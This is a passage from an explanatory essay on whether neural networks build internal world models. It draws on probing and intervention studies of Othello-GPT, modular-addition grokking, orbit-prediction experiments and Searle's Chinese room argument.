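They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Some of the probes were linear. Others were small networks with one hidden layer, which can do more computation of their own. The lowest error rates in any layer, in per cent, were:

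| Network | Linear probe | Non-linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 26.7 | 25.4 |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6 | 9.4 |
| Trained on random games | 20.4 | 1.7 |

The top row, for the random network, is the control. A non-linear probe did hardly better there than a linear one, although it might in principle have worked out the board by itself from a scrambled record of the moves. So the trained network must have worked out most of the board. An error rate of 1.7 per cent means about one wrong square per board, while 9.4 per cent means about six, so the championship network had a much worse record of the board. This agrees with the behavioural tests, in which a network trained on championship games often failed to treat different routes to the same position alike.

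### Mine and yours

Li and colleagues concluded from the poor results of the linear probes that the network had no simple linear encoding of the board. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, showed that it did, and wrote up the finding as a personal project in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) gives a fuller account.

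Nanda's probes classified discs as "mine" (belonging to the player about to move) or "yours", instead of black or white. With these labels, a linear probe was right about 91 per cent of the time in the first layer and 99.6 per cent in the best one. Linear probes using the black and white labels never got above 80 per cent.

Once we know whose turn it is, labelling discs "mine" or "yours" gives the same information as labelling them black or white, but converting between the two requires multiplication. Suppose +1 means "mine" and −1 means "yours", and +1 also means black's turn and −1 white's. Their product is then +1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one. A linear probe can only add, so it could not recover the colours, whereas the non-linear probes could make the conversion. The network did not need to make it, because the rules for legal moves depend only on which discs belong to the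 player whose turn it is.

Li and colleagues had looked for the right facts but described them in an unsuitable way. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that a network lacks a world model.

A probe's success can also be weak evidence that a model has computed much. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that linear probes succeed even on a single-layer version of Othello-GPT. This is partly because discs never leave the board in Othello, so a square is occupied if and only if it appears among the moves or is one of the four central squares, which start full. A linear function of the input can compute that, so the definition of a learned world model that Li and colleagues published in 2025 would exclude it. Working out which player owns each disc is harder. A probe with 91 per cent accuracy gets about six squares wrong on each board, while one with 99.6 per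 cent accuracy gets about one square wrong in every four boards. The improvement over the later layers is better evidence of computation than the high starting accuracy.

### Changing the board inside the network

Li and colleagues tested whether Othello-GPT used its record of the board by altering the record one disc at a time. They calculated which small changes to the network's activity would change the probe's output to the new colour, and applied them step by step. They had to repeat this in each layer from the middle of the network onwards, because the later layers also received unaltered information and partly restored the old colour.

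They then compared the network's highest-ranked moves with the legal moves on the altered board. If that board had eight legal moves, they took the network's top eight and counted every illegal move included and every legal move left out. Nanda and colleagues repeated the experiment more simply, by adding a fixed list of numbers, the "mine", "yours" or "empty" direction, to the activity in each layer. The average numbers of errors, over 1,000 cases in each row, were:

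| Change to the board | Without intervention | With intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Disc changes colour, reachable board (Li and colleagues) | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Disc changes colour, unreachable board (Li and colleagues) | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Disc changes colour (Nanda and colleagues) | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Disc disappears (Nanda and colleagues) | 2.73 | 0.02 |

Each illegal move in the network's list takes the place of a legal one, so errors come in pairs. An average of 0.12 errors therefore means the list was perfect in at least 94 per cent of cases.

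The second row shows the most impressive result. The network listed the correct moves almost every time, even though no sequence of legal moves leads to these boards. The training games therefore cannot have contained them, so the network cannot have memorised which moves are legal on them. Resetting the corridor counter gives the same kind of result.

The internal board does not account for everything Othello-GPT does, however. Nanda and colleagues compared the layer where the probes first got all 64 squares right with the layer where the legal moves first came out right. From about the middle of the game, the moves were sometimes right in an earlier layer than the board, and more often so towards the end. Late in a game there are few empty squares, and most of them are likely to be legal moves, so cruder rules may be enough. But changing the internal board in late positions still changed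 the moves correctly, with an average of 0.11 errors. The network seems to combine a model of the board with shortcuts, much as Li and colleagues later suggested many networks do.

### Many local rules

A programmer would keep an Othello board up to date with a single procedure that looks along every line from the new disc after each move and turns over any trapped discs. In 2024, *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* suggested that Othello-GPT instead combined many separate rules, each confined to a small part of the board.

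*How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours* traces one rule in detail. If the last move was A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the network shifts its record of B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours". This is sensible because the opponent has just played at the end of that row and may have captured discs along it. The rule applies only to that row, and when it is wrong, as it sometimes is, later layers have to correct it. The paper hypothesises that many similar rules produce the network's record of the whole board, but does not show this.

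The 2024 group found other local rules in the step from the board to the legal moves. A move is legal if at least one line from its square has the right pattern of discs, and there are 1,036 such patterns on the board. In three of the later layers, individual neurons detected about three-quarters of these patterns almost perfectly. But switching off one such neuron in the middle layers lowered the probability of its move by only about 1.5 percentage points on average. Other neurons responded mainly to how far the game had gone, regardless of the moves played.

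The network's design makes a single procedure difficult. A program that updates the board needs the finished board from the previous move. Beckmann and Queloz explain that this type of network processes all the moves in parallel, and each layer can use only what is available at that layer for the earlier moves, not results from later layers. Nanda and colleagues calculate that full move-by-move updating would take about 60 layers, one for each move, and Othello-GPT has eight. One reader of the 2024 report thought a collection of local rules might be close to the best possible solution under these limits.

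Later work has complicated this account without replacing it. *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, the write-up of a bachelor's thesis, proposes that some parts of the network copy the colour of each square from earlier moves. Its author also had a theory of how other parts compute which discs to flip, but his tests disproved it. He regards his results as possible mild evidence against the 2024 account of what individual neurons do. If the copying is real, the network reuses unfinished versions of earlier boards, which is closer to updating than a set of unrelated rules would be.

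Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven types of language model on Othello, including versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen. They matched the models' internal features to the board without labelled examples, with up to 99 per cent accuracy, and found that the features were very similar across models. These results make it unlikely that the internal board is a peculiarity of one network or a product of how researchers trained their probes, but they do not show how any of the seven models computes the board.

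### The rules and the record

Othello-GPT has a state representation even if the 2024 group is right that it relies on many separate rules. One set of rules fills in a record of all 64 squares, and another set works from that record. An experimenter can change the record without changing the list of moves played, and the network's next moves then fit the changed record. The corridor heuristics, by contrast, went straight from recent moves to a list of legal moves, with no record of position in between.

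The local rules take the place of a general procedure for updating the board. A person who knows how discs are captured can apply that rule to any square, and could quickly adapt to a ten-by-ten board. A network with separate rules for separate squares would have no rules for the new ones. It models the state of this board well, but has only a piecemeal version of the rules of Othello.

The word "heuristic" can obscure this distinction. *The Heuristics Hypothesis*, a forum post, argues that neural networks consist only of heuristics and generalise by combining them in new ways. It defines a heuristic as a simple local function, such as a lookup, a sum or a logical condition. By that definition, the corridor counter also consists only of heuristics, since it only adds, subtracts and compares. So finding simple parts does not show that a network lacks a model, because any model that runs on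 a computer is made of simple parts.

### Adding on a circle

Othello-GPT is an example of a network that keeps a record of the world without having a tidy procedure. The best-known example of a network acquiring a tidy procedure, or "building logic", comes from arithmetic, and Beckmann and Queloz describe it in detail. In 2023, Nanda and other colleagues trained a one-layer network to add numbers modulo 113, which means adding them and keeping the remainder after division by 113, as on a 12-hour clock but with 113 in place of 12. For example, 55 + 71 is 126, so the answer is 13. The network was trained on some of the possible sums with their answers, but was given no definition of addition or remainders.

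This network went through grokking, the late jump from memorised answers to a general rule. Its accuracy on the training sums was close to perfect from early in training, but its accuracy on sums outside the training data rose sharply to nearly 100 per cent only after about 10,000 passes through the training data.

By examining the weights, the researchers found that the network had learned to treat addition as rotation. It represents the number a as an angle of 2πka/113, where k is a whole number that sets how fast the angle turns. It stores the sine and cosine of each angle, and combines them by the standard formulas, such as:

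cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

Going past a full circle brings the angle back to the start, so the remainder takes care of itself. The network then gives each possible answer c a score:

score(c) = Σ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

The sum runs over several values of k. For the right answer, every cosine equals 1. A single value of k is not enough to pick it out reliably, as the scores for 55 + 71 show. The values 1, 28 and 40 are only an illustration, and the real network used five:

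| Answer c | k = 1 | k = 28 | k = 40 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 (correct) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 3.00 |
| 14 | 0.998 | 0.014 | −0.608 | 0.40 |
| 17 | 0.975 | 0.998 | −0.864 | 1.11 |

With k = 1, the answer 14 scores almost as well as the correct answer, 13. With k = 28, 14 scores much lower, but 17 scores almost as well as 13. Only 13 scores well for every k.

The researchers also tracked how the rotation procedure replaced memorised answers during training. At various points, they switched off the parts of the network that carried out the procedure, to measure how well the memorised answers did alone. They also switched off everything else, to measure how well the procedure did alone. The procedure formed gradually while memorised answers still dominated. Accuracy rose sharply later, as the network lost the memorised answers. This sharp rise appeared only when training included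 a penalty for large weights, which favours a compact solution.

This is close to the kind of evidence neuroscientists got from the patient H.M. Researchers could remove either way of answering and measure the other, within one network and on one task. This is good evidence for a difference in kind in the mechanism sense. It also shows how little task performance can reveal, since performance on the training sums gave no sign of the difference. But the difference emerged gradually, with both mechanisms present for much of the training as the balance between them shifted.

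It is less clear that the network has a world model. Its angles represent remainders, and rotating them corresponds to adding. But the final angle represents only the sum, which the network outputs as its answer. By the 2025 definition, such a model is not emergent, because the output already contains it. The result is better evidence that the network uses a general procedure than that it models anything outside the task.

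### Addition in language models

The one-layer network was trained only on these sums. In 2024, Nikankin and colleagues reported that language models do ordinary addition with a collection of heuristics. Some work out the last digit, or whether the answer is odd or even, and others estimate how large it is. The models in that study are now old, but a 2025 analysis by researchers at Anthropic found something similar in Claude 3.5, a larger model.

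Beckmann and Queloz describe how Claude 3.5 added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the sum at about 92, another computed that it must end in 5, and a third that it must end in 95. The model combined these results to get 95.

The first two pathways would have been enough, because 95 is the closest number to 92 that ends in 5. If the estimate is always within 4 of the true sum and the last digit is always right, combining them always gives the right answer. Two rules that are each too weak to solve the problem can therefore form a correct method together, but only over a limited range. An estimate with the same percentage error will be too rough for much larger numbers, whereas carrying the one works for numbers of any length, provided the system keeps track of the digits.

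These heuristics also have something in common with the rotation procedure. The last digit of a sum is its remainder after division by 10, and Beckmann and Queloz cite several studies from 2024 and 2025, including one by Kantamneni and Tegmark, which suggest that large models also add by combining operations at several frequencies. The small network, too, used five partial calculations, none of which was reliable alone. The clearest difference is that its parts formed one compact scheme, while the larger models' parts do several different jobs and overlap.

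Language models may also contain a correct procedure that doesn't control the answer. Beckmann and Queloz describe 2025 research on syllogisms, arguments such as "All A are B, all B are C, so some A are C". The research found a circuit that processed the logical form correctly, but other mechanisms that responded to the content often outweighed it. A model was less likely to accept a valid argument concluding that some apples are institutions than one concluding that all apples are fruits. So a model that answers wrongly may still have learned the logic, and it may get the argument about fruit right because of the content.

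### Space in language models

Researchers can compare a network's record of an Othello board with the real board, but most text describes situations less exactly. Spatial descriptions are a convenient middle case. Researchers had already used probes to find the latitude and longitude of places in language models, though a rough map can also be recovered from counts of which words occur together. In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) looked for a representation of where objects stand in relation to each other. They gave a small Llama 3.2 model sentences such as "The cup is above the table", made from 61 objects and six relations.

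Linear probes identified the relation almost perfectly, but this means little by itself, because the word for the relation is in the sentence. The arrangement of the relations is more interesting. If the model represents space with three axes, "below" should point in the opposite direction from "above", and "above and left" should be the sum of "above" and "left". Tehenan and colleagues measured how far each pair was from being exactly opposite, so that 0 degrees is perfect and 90 degrees means the two are unrelated. They did this in the model's full activity and again after reducing the activity to the few dimensions in which it varied most. In the deepest layer they tested, the results were:

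| Pair | Full activity | Reduced activity |
|---|---|---|
| Left and right | 15° | 5° |
| Above and below | 63° | 12° |
| In front and behind | 84° | 6° |

The sums showed the same pattern. Diagonal relations such as "above and left" were on average 67 degrees from the predicted direction in the full activity and 6 degrees in the reduced activity. The model's activity therefore contains a small part laid out much like physical space, but in the activity as a whole, "in front" and "behind" are nearly unrelated.

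Tehenan and colleagues also added the direction for a relation to the model's activity, and concluded that the model uses this part of its activity to make predictions. They counted a trial as a success if the output contained the word for the added relation. This is a weak criterion, because the added direction might simply make that word more likely. When researchers at Anthropic amplified the activity that represents the Golden Gate Bridge in an earlier Claude model, the model named the bridge when asked about the highest-calorie food at McDonald's. The amplified activity affected the output, but the answer was not a correct inference about an altered world.

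The Othello experiments met a higher standard, because changing one disc altered which moves were legal on other squares. An equivalent test for space would begin with a cup above a table and a book to the left of the cup. The experimenter would change only the cup's position in the model's activity and ask where the book is relative to the table. If the model used a layout of the scene, its answer should change too.

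In *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026), Zhong, Liao and colleagues trained small networks to find routes through maps with 100 junctions. The networks were about 97 per cent accurate. The researchers then compared a network's internal activity on different routes that had the same goal and were about to reach the same junction. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated, the average similarity for these pairs was 0.22 on maps resembling city streets, compared with 0.03 for unrelated pairs. Networks trained to predict four steps at once scored 0.32, and a further change to the training raised this to 0.38.

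So a network can be good at finding routes even if its internal states in the same situation are not nearly the same. But the comparison covers all the activity in the final layer, so overall similarity could be low even if a few directions recorded the position exactly and the rest recorded the route so far. A probe followed by an intervention could distinguish this case from one where the network has no single record of position.

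Predicting further ahead also had an unwanted effect. Zhong and colleagues made a tiny example with two routes, A to C to E and B to D to E. Because C and D both lead to E, a model trained to predict two steps ahead began to favour a step from A to D, although no street connected them. Training that brings together states with the same future can therefore damage a model of which steps are possible.

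### The charge of circularity

Richens and colleagues warn that intervention tests risk circular reasoning, based on the 2024 theorem by Richens and Everitt. They argue that if a system must have a causal model to behave well under enough changes, then requiring it to respond consistently amounts to assuming that it has one.

The Othello experiments did not assume a consistent response. If the record of the board had played no part in Othello-GPT's choices, the error count would have stayed near 2.7. Passing a good test is supposed to imply the conclusion, so that alone does not make a test circular.

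Richens and colleagues also complain that, because researchers train their probes on labelled examples, it can be unclear whether the world model is in the network, the probe or both together. In the Othello experiment, it is fairly clearly in the network. The probes were trained on boards, not on lists of legal moves. The rules of the game connect a changed disc to the new list of legal moves, and neither the probe nor the numbers added to the activity contain those rules, so the network must have supplied the connection. The complaint applies more strongly to the spatial experiment, where the researchers added a direction for "above" and then looked for the word "above".

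The objection is a useful warning about failed interventions, since a network might have an accurate model and still respond badly because the change disturbed something else or the network kept a second copy of the same information. Richens and colleagues accept a similar limit on their own method, which extracts a model from an agent's choices. The method may fail on an agent that knows its environment well but plans badly, and they note that a probe might succeed in that case.

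The claim that consistent behaviour amounts to having a causal model is too strong unless the changes are varied enough. The corridor counter responds perfectly when somebody resets its count, but not when the wall moves. Changing discs likewise tests whether Othello-GPT uses a record of the board, but not what the network would do if the rules of the game changed. Learned rules tied to particular squares would probably be of little help then.

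## How networks adapt to new problems: the planetary orbit studies

Othello-GPT uses its record of the board to choose legal moves, but it might not use that record to learn something else about the board, such as which player has more discs. Vafa and colleagues, whose 2025 study is also the source of the corridor example, devised a test for this. They give a trained network a little more training on a new problem, then examine how it applies what it has learned to new inputs.

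A few examples are compatible with many rules, so every learner has to favour some rules over others. These preferences are its inductive bias. Roughly, the no-free-lunch theorem is that no learner does better than another on average if any rule could have produced the examples. A learner therefore does well only when its bias suits the problem. Vafa and colleagues argue that a network with a world model should favour rules that depend only on the state of the world. They call their test an inductive bias probe, but unlike the probes used on Othello-GPT, it does not read the network's internal activity.

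### Scoring a bias

For the corridor, the researchers invent a task by assigning 0 or 1 to each position at random. They label 100 sequences of moves with the number for the position where each one ends, train the network on them, and record its predictions for other sequences. They do this for 100 such tasks, starting each time from the original network. There may be several acceptable ways to extend the examples, so they don't mark individual predictions right or wrong. They compare predictions in pairs and calculate two scores:

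R = probability of the same prediction for two sequences that end in the same state

D = 1 − probability of the same prediction for two sequences that end in different states

R measures how well the network respects the state, and D how well it distinguishes one state from another.

Suppose the further training uses only two sequences: "right", which ends at position 2, and "right, right, right, left", which ends at position 3. There are four ways to label the two positions, so four tasks are possible. One network generalises by position and the other by the last move. The table gives their predictions in each task for four new sequences.

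| New sequence | Position | Predictions by position | Predictions by last move |
|---|---|---|---|
| right, right | 3 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 |
| right four times, left twice | 3 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 |
| right, left, right | 2 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 |
| right, right, left | 2 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 |

The network that uses position always gives the same prediction for sequences that end in the same place, so its R is 1. Its D is 0.5, because random labels for two positions coincide half the time. The network that uses the last move has an R of 0.5 and a D of 0.25. A network that gave every sequence the same answer would have an R of 1 but a D of 0, so the test needs both scores. Vafa and colleagues rescale their published scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is the score of an uninformative network.

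### Corridors and boards

They tested five types of network, all of which had learned to choose legal moves almost without error. One was a transformer, the type behind most language models, which can look back over all earlier inputs. The other four carry a running summary from one step to the next. The table shows in brackets the score of a network of the same type that started the invented tasks with random weights.

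| Network | Corridor R | Corridor D | Othello R | Othello D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.57 (0.35) | 0.80 (0.75) | 0.63 (0.23) | 0.80 (0.99) |
| LSTM | 0.78 (0.46) | 0.92 (0.72) | 0.56 (0.44) | 0.61 (0.68) |
| Transformer | 0.48 (0.27) | 0.68 (0.74) | 0.70 (0.71) | 0.62 (0.84) |
| Mamba | 0.57 (0.26) | 0.87 (0.77) | 0.68 (0.30) | 0.73 (0.93) |
| Mamba-2 | 0.62 (0.24) | 0.86 (0.79) | 0.65 (0.47) | 0.69 (0.90) |

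In the corridor, learning to predict moves raised R for every type of network, but even the best scored well below the counter, which scored 1. The networks did better in corridors with two or three positions. In Othello, learning to predict moves lowered D for all five types.

A low D is hard to interpret. Two Othello boards that differ by one disc are different states, and the invented tasks label them independently, but a network with an accurate record of the board might reasonably give them the same answer because they are so alike. A low R is more informative because, like a failed compression test, it means that what the networks learned depended on something about the route to a state and not only on the state itself.

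Vafa and colleagues also trained the networks on three more natural tasks, such as judging which colour has more discs. On that task, the transformer already trained to predict moves was right 95.6 per cent of the time, compared with 75.4 per cent for one that started from random weights. So it had learned something useful about the board from predicting moves, even though its R had barely changed and its D had fallen.

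They conclude that networks with better scores did better on these tasks. As support, they divide R by 1 − D and correlate the result with performance, but they publish the correlations without their signs. When recalculated from the published scores, the correlations with accuracy have the same sizes, from 0.48 to 0.96, but all three are negative, so networks with higher combined scores tended to be less accurate. R alone correlates positively with accuracy, at about 0.5 to 0.8 across the ten networks.

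Positions 2, 3 and 4 in the corridor allow the same moves, and the networks distinguished them from each other less well than from the two ends. One of the Mamba networks, for example, had a D of 0.76 for positions with the same legal moves and 0.93 for positions with different ones. All five types of network showed this gap in both the corridor and Othello. When the researchers trained a network to output the whole Othello board, it often got discs wrong but still produced a board with the correct legal moves.

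When the networks learn a new task from a few examples, they seem to rely more on the distinctions that mattered most in their original training. But they can represent more than which moves are legal now. A network that keeps giving correct lists in the corridor must still distinguish position 2 from position 3.

### Predicting orbits without forces

In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves in an ellipse with the Sun at one focus. This let astronomers predict planetary positions very accurately, but did not explain why planets move this way. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from a law of gravitation, F = Gm₁m₂/r², where F is the force between two bodies, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025), Vafa says that Kepler's and Newton's models worked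 equally well on one task, but that Newton's ideas also applied to new tasks.

Vafa and colleagues tested whether a network trained to predict orbits would learn Newtonian mechanics. They trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems, or 20 billion tokens. They gave it the positions of the planets and their sun at regular intervals, but no masses, speeds or forces. On orbits outside the training data, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999. R² is the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions account for, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. Planets move so little between observations that guessing each planet stays where it is would score about 0.998, based on the published errors. But the network's average squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that guess's.

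The researchers then trained the network to output the force on each planet in our solar system, using the true forces at 1 per cent of the points as examples. Its predictions at the other points were poor. For comparison, they gave the true masses, positions and velocities to a simple program that averages the two most similar examples, and it predicted the forces well.

In a larger test, the researchers trained the network on the size of the force in about 10,000 simulated systems. They then used symbolic regression, a computer search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to describe its predictions. Five samples produced five different formulas, none of them resembling Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), and another was F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). Three of the five left out distance. Symbolic regression on the comparison program's predictions gave Newton's law every time.

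This comparison is not quite fair, because the program received each planet's mass and the network did not. A planet's path hardly depends on its own mass, so the positions contain almost no information about that mass. The researchers partly made up for this by including two points from each test system in the training examples. The solar system test largely avoids the problem because the researchers scaled the forces so that the largest in each orbit was 1, and the network failed there too. It also failed in a version with two bodies of similar mass, where both bodies move noticeably.

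Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it constructed a different law for each sample. But the five samples were random selections of predictions from the same network after the same further training. If the network used one complicated rule that no short formula fits, the samples could still yield five different formulas. The result is good evidence that the network did not learn to apply Newton's law, but weaker evidence that it applied several other laws.

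The researchers ran a small version of the test on o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, three language models from 2025. Each model received 450 positions from a simulated orbit and the size of the force at ten of them, with no hint that those ten numbers were forces. Most of the models' predictions for the other positions were poor, although models like these can state Newton's law when asked. Much stronger models have since appeared.

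### Ellipses or forces

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trace part of the failure to how the network received its coordinates. Vafa and colleagues had divided each axis into 7,000 bins and represented each bin by its own list of 768 numbers, initially random, so the network had to learn which bins were close together. In the trained network that Vafa's group had released, Liu and colleagues found that the best linear readout of position from these lists had an R² of only 0.86. A circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clumps. They argue that a network without a good map of space cannot work out distances, let alone a force that depends on distance.

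Using fewer bins improved the map in their tests but made positions less precise, so they gave new networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers. But small errors built up when these networks predicted from their own predictions, and the predicted planets fell into the sun or flew off to infinity. Adding small random errors to the past positions during training taught the networks to handle inaccurate inputs. With this change, networks that used ordinary numbers predicted better than those that used bins, however much data they had.

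Even then, the networks did not represent force precisely until Liu and colleagues reduced the context, the number of past positions a network can use. They trained linear readouts on the networks' internal activity, some for force and others for the size, shape and orientation of the ellipse. The R² values were approximately:

| Quantity | Context of 100 positions | Context of 2 positions |
|---|---|---|
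| Ellipse | 0.998 | 0.9 |
| Force | 0.9 | 0.999 |

It is easy to see why a context of 2 favours force. If nothing pulled on a planet, it would repeat its last step in a straight line, so its next position would be twice its current position minus the previous one. Gravity adds a correction equal to the acceleration times the square of the time step:

next ≈ 2 × current − previous + acceleration × (time step)²

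Suppose a planet circles a star at (0, 0) at a distance of 1, where the star's pull gives it an acceleration of 1, and its position is recorded every 0.2 units of time. It was at (0.980, −0.199) and is now at (1, 0). If it kept moving in a straight line at the same speed, it would next reach (1.020, 0.199). The star's pull shifts this by 1 × 0.2² = 0.04 to (0.980, 0.199), which matches the true position to three decimal places. The network mainly has to supply this correction, which is the force divided by the planet's mass, multiplied by the square of the time step.

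A network with 100 positions can instead fit an ellipse to them and predict the planet's path by continuing round the curve. If the star is at a known focus, three exact positions determine the ellipse, and extra ones help to average out errors. Liu and colleagues found that networks with longer contexts predicted long stretches of an orbit more accurately, which they attribute to this geometric method being less sensitive to noise.

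Two networks trained for the same task can have different internal models, and the one whose model is further from the causal law can perform better. Someone choosing between them by their long-range predictions would pick the Keplerian model over the Newtonian one. Better performance on a single task is therefore not a reliable sign that a network's internal model is closer to the causal law.

The two models overlap somewhat, though. Each network encodes the other's quantities with an R² of about 0.9, and at context lengths between 2 and 100 the scores change steadily from one pattern to the other. For a star of known mass, a planet's position and velocity determine its ellipse, and the ellipse and the planet's place on it determine the force per unit of mass. The networks differ more in which facts are linearly encoded in their activity than in which facts could be worked out from it.

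The 0.999 result for force is also weaker evidence than it looks. The formula above can be rearranged to give the acceleration as a linear combination of three successive positions. A network that has the last two positions and accurately predicts the next one therefore has nearly everything needed for a linear readout of the force's direction and components, however it makes the prediction. The network with a context of 2 also encoded the strength of the force almost perfectly. This is better evidence that it computes something like Newton's law, because the strength is not a linear function of positions.

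### Further training against linear probes

Liu and colleagues measured what their networks encode, while Vafa and colleagues measured how a network adapts. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, applied both methods to a replication of the orbit experiment, using a transformer of the same size. They tested each method on 50 sets of orbits outside the range of the original training. The correlations with the true force were:

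| Method | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Linear probe on the input | 0.45 |
| Linear probe on the unchanged network | 0.91 |
| Further training of the last layer only | 0.65 |
| Further training of the whole network | 0.05 |

The network apparently encoded a good deal about force before the further training and lost much of it afterwards. Internò and colleagues found that this training weakened the network's encoding of speed and of distance from the star, but not of mass. They argue that the adaptation test damages what it is supposed to measure because its set of examples is narrow, with every star having the same mass. This criticism applies more to the solar system test than to the larger one, which included stars of many different masses, according to Vafa and colleagues.

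Further training can mislead in the other direction too, by making a network seem to have known more than it did. Internò and colleagues also trained networks on simulated supernovae, which the networks predicted badly. A linear probe for the energy of the gas was off by about 140 per cent on average, but further training of a whole network reduced the error to 18 per cent by supplying knowledge that the network did not have before.

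These results undermine any argument that a network has no model because it fails to adapt to a new problem. A network can encode a quantity and still not use it when learning a new task. The results do not refute the narrower claim that the network has no inductive bias towards Newton's law. A network that stops representing distance while learning about a force that depends on distance clearly has a bias towards something else.

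A linear probe cannot show that a network uses force to predict orbits. To test that, a researcher would need to change the encoded force and check whether the predicted path changes to match, much like the interventions on Othello-GPT. *Where Structure Enters a World Model* (Christou, Kar and colleagues, 2026) provides indirect evidence that a network can encode a quantity without using it to make predictions. The researchers trained orbit predictors to output physical quantities as well as positions. Training on angular momentum, which stays constant as a planet orbits its star, improved the predicted orbits. But across the experiments, more accurate readouts of physical quantities did not always lead to better long-range predictions.

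### Is an ellipse a world model?

Liu and colleagues call the network that encodes ellipses a curve-fitter that has in effect memorised its training data, and they reserve true understanding for models of the governing mechanism. Liu is more generous in *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, a blog post about the same research, where he says that the network has a Keplerian world model and that world models are not unique. People can predict where a ball will land without solving Newton's equations, perhaps by extending a familiar curve, and he does not think this shows that they lack a model of the ball.

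*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) distinguishes task performance from an internal world model by comparing two versions of an imaginary device that predicts where Mars will appear in the sky. One draws a smooth path through the recorded angles. The other calculates where Earth and Mars are on their orbits and derives the angles from those positions. Only the second device has parts that correspond to the orbits.

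Liu's network falls between the two. Its task was much easier than Kepler's, because it received positions in space, while he had to work from angles seen from a moving Earth. The ellipse it fitted still goes beyond the data, since someone could use its size, shape and orientation to work out how close the planet will come to its star before the planet gets there. An ellipse with the star at one focus also rules out most paths, whereas a flexible enough curve can fit almost any path. The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* makes a related comparison with Ptolemy's astronomers, who predicted planetary positions for a thousand years by stacking circles on circles. By the definition used for the corridor, the ellipse is a world model of the orbit's geometry, though not of its causes, because it corresponds to part of the world and facts about that part follow from it.

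The difference would matter if, say, a rocket engine pushed the planet onto a new path and then shut off. A network that uses the last two positions should predict correctly once it has two positions from after the push. One that fits an ellipse to the last 100 would mix positions from two orbits. But if the star suddenly doubled in mass, both networks would predict incorrectly, because every star in their training data had the same mass. Even the network that encodes force has learned only how a star of that mass pulls on a planet, which is much less than the law of gravitation.

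Failing to find Newton's law in a network therefore does not show that it has no world model. Vafa and colleagues acknowledge that their test requires someone to specify a model in advance. For the orbits, they also had to choose how to describe the state, and they used masses, positions and velocities. A network that described the same orbits by their ellipses might do badly just because its description differed from theirs. The first linear probes on Othello-GPT did badly for a similar reason, because they looked for black and white discs. Liu and colleagues found the ellipses in networks of their own that received coordinates in a different form, so we still don't know whether the original network had such a model.

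Little in the training data would have led that network to Newton's laws. Vafa and colleagues generated the orbits from Kepler's equation and left out the planets' pull on one another, so every path was an exact ellipse. A person who had seen only such orbits and knew Kepler's laws but not Newton's could predict them all but would still have trouble predicting the forces. Liu suggests training networks on more varied kinds of motion, including chaotic systems, where extending a simple curve no longer works but Newton's laws still apply.

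## Whether having a model amounts to understanding

A network that encoded the force on a planet and used it to predict the planet's path would pass every test described so far. Some philosophers would still deny that it understands anything about planets. Their objection concerns the category sense of a difference in kind.

### The Chinese room

The best-known argument of this kind comes from the philosopher John Searle. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), he imagined himself locked in a room with sheets of Chinese writing, which he can't read, and a rule book in English. People outside pass in more Chinese, and he uses the rule book to choose which symbols to pass back, identifying each symbol only by its shape. Unknown to him, some of the sheets contain a story and others contain questions about it, and his answers are as good as a native speaker's. He still doesn't understand a word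 of Chinese. A computer running the same rules as a program would do only what he did, so Searle concluded that the program would not make the computer understand Chinese either.

He later reduced the argument to three premises and a conclusion:

1. A program handles symbols according to their form, without reference to what they mean.
2. Minds have contents. A thought about a hamburger, for instance, is about a hamburger.
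3. Handling symbols according to their form is not enough to give them content.
4. So running a program is not enough to give a system a mind.

Few people dispute the second premise. Critics of the first premise point out that a running program is also a physical process, whose states can have causes outside the computer. The corridor counter's number, for example, goes up because somebody has moved to the right. The argument depends mostly on the third premise, which Searle supports with the Chinese room thought experiment.

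Searle directed his argument at programs that had a kind of model. Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale had written programs that answered questions about stories using a "script", a stored outline of what usually happens in a setting such as a restaurant. If a customer's hamburger arrived burnt and he stormed out without paying, such a program could conclude that he had not eaten it, even though that was not in the story.

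Searle could also run the corridor counter in his room. Suppose each slip of paper that comes in has one of three unfamiliar symbols on it. Searle starts with one pebble in a bowl. Following the rule book, he adds a pebble for the first symbol, removes one for the second and does nothing for the third. He then passes out one of three cards, depending on whether the bowl holds one pebble, five pebbles or some number in between. Searle has no idea that there is a corridor, even though the pebbles are a perfect record of the walker's position and an experimenter could change that record by dropping in another pebble.

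Searle's argument, unlike Block's, applies to any program, because a patient enough person could carry it out by hand. Block objected that his lookup table did too little to count as intelligent, so his objection gets weaker as the process gets richer. If Searle is right, finding a world model in a network can never be enough to show that the network understands.

### The system and the robot

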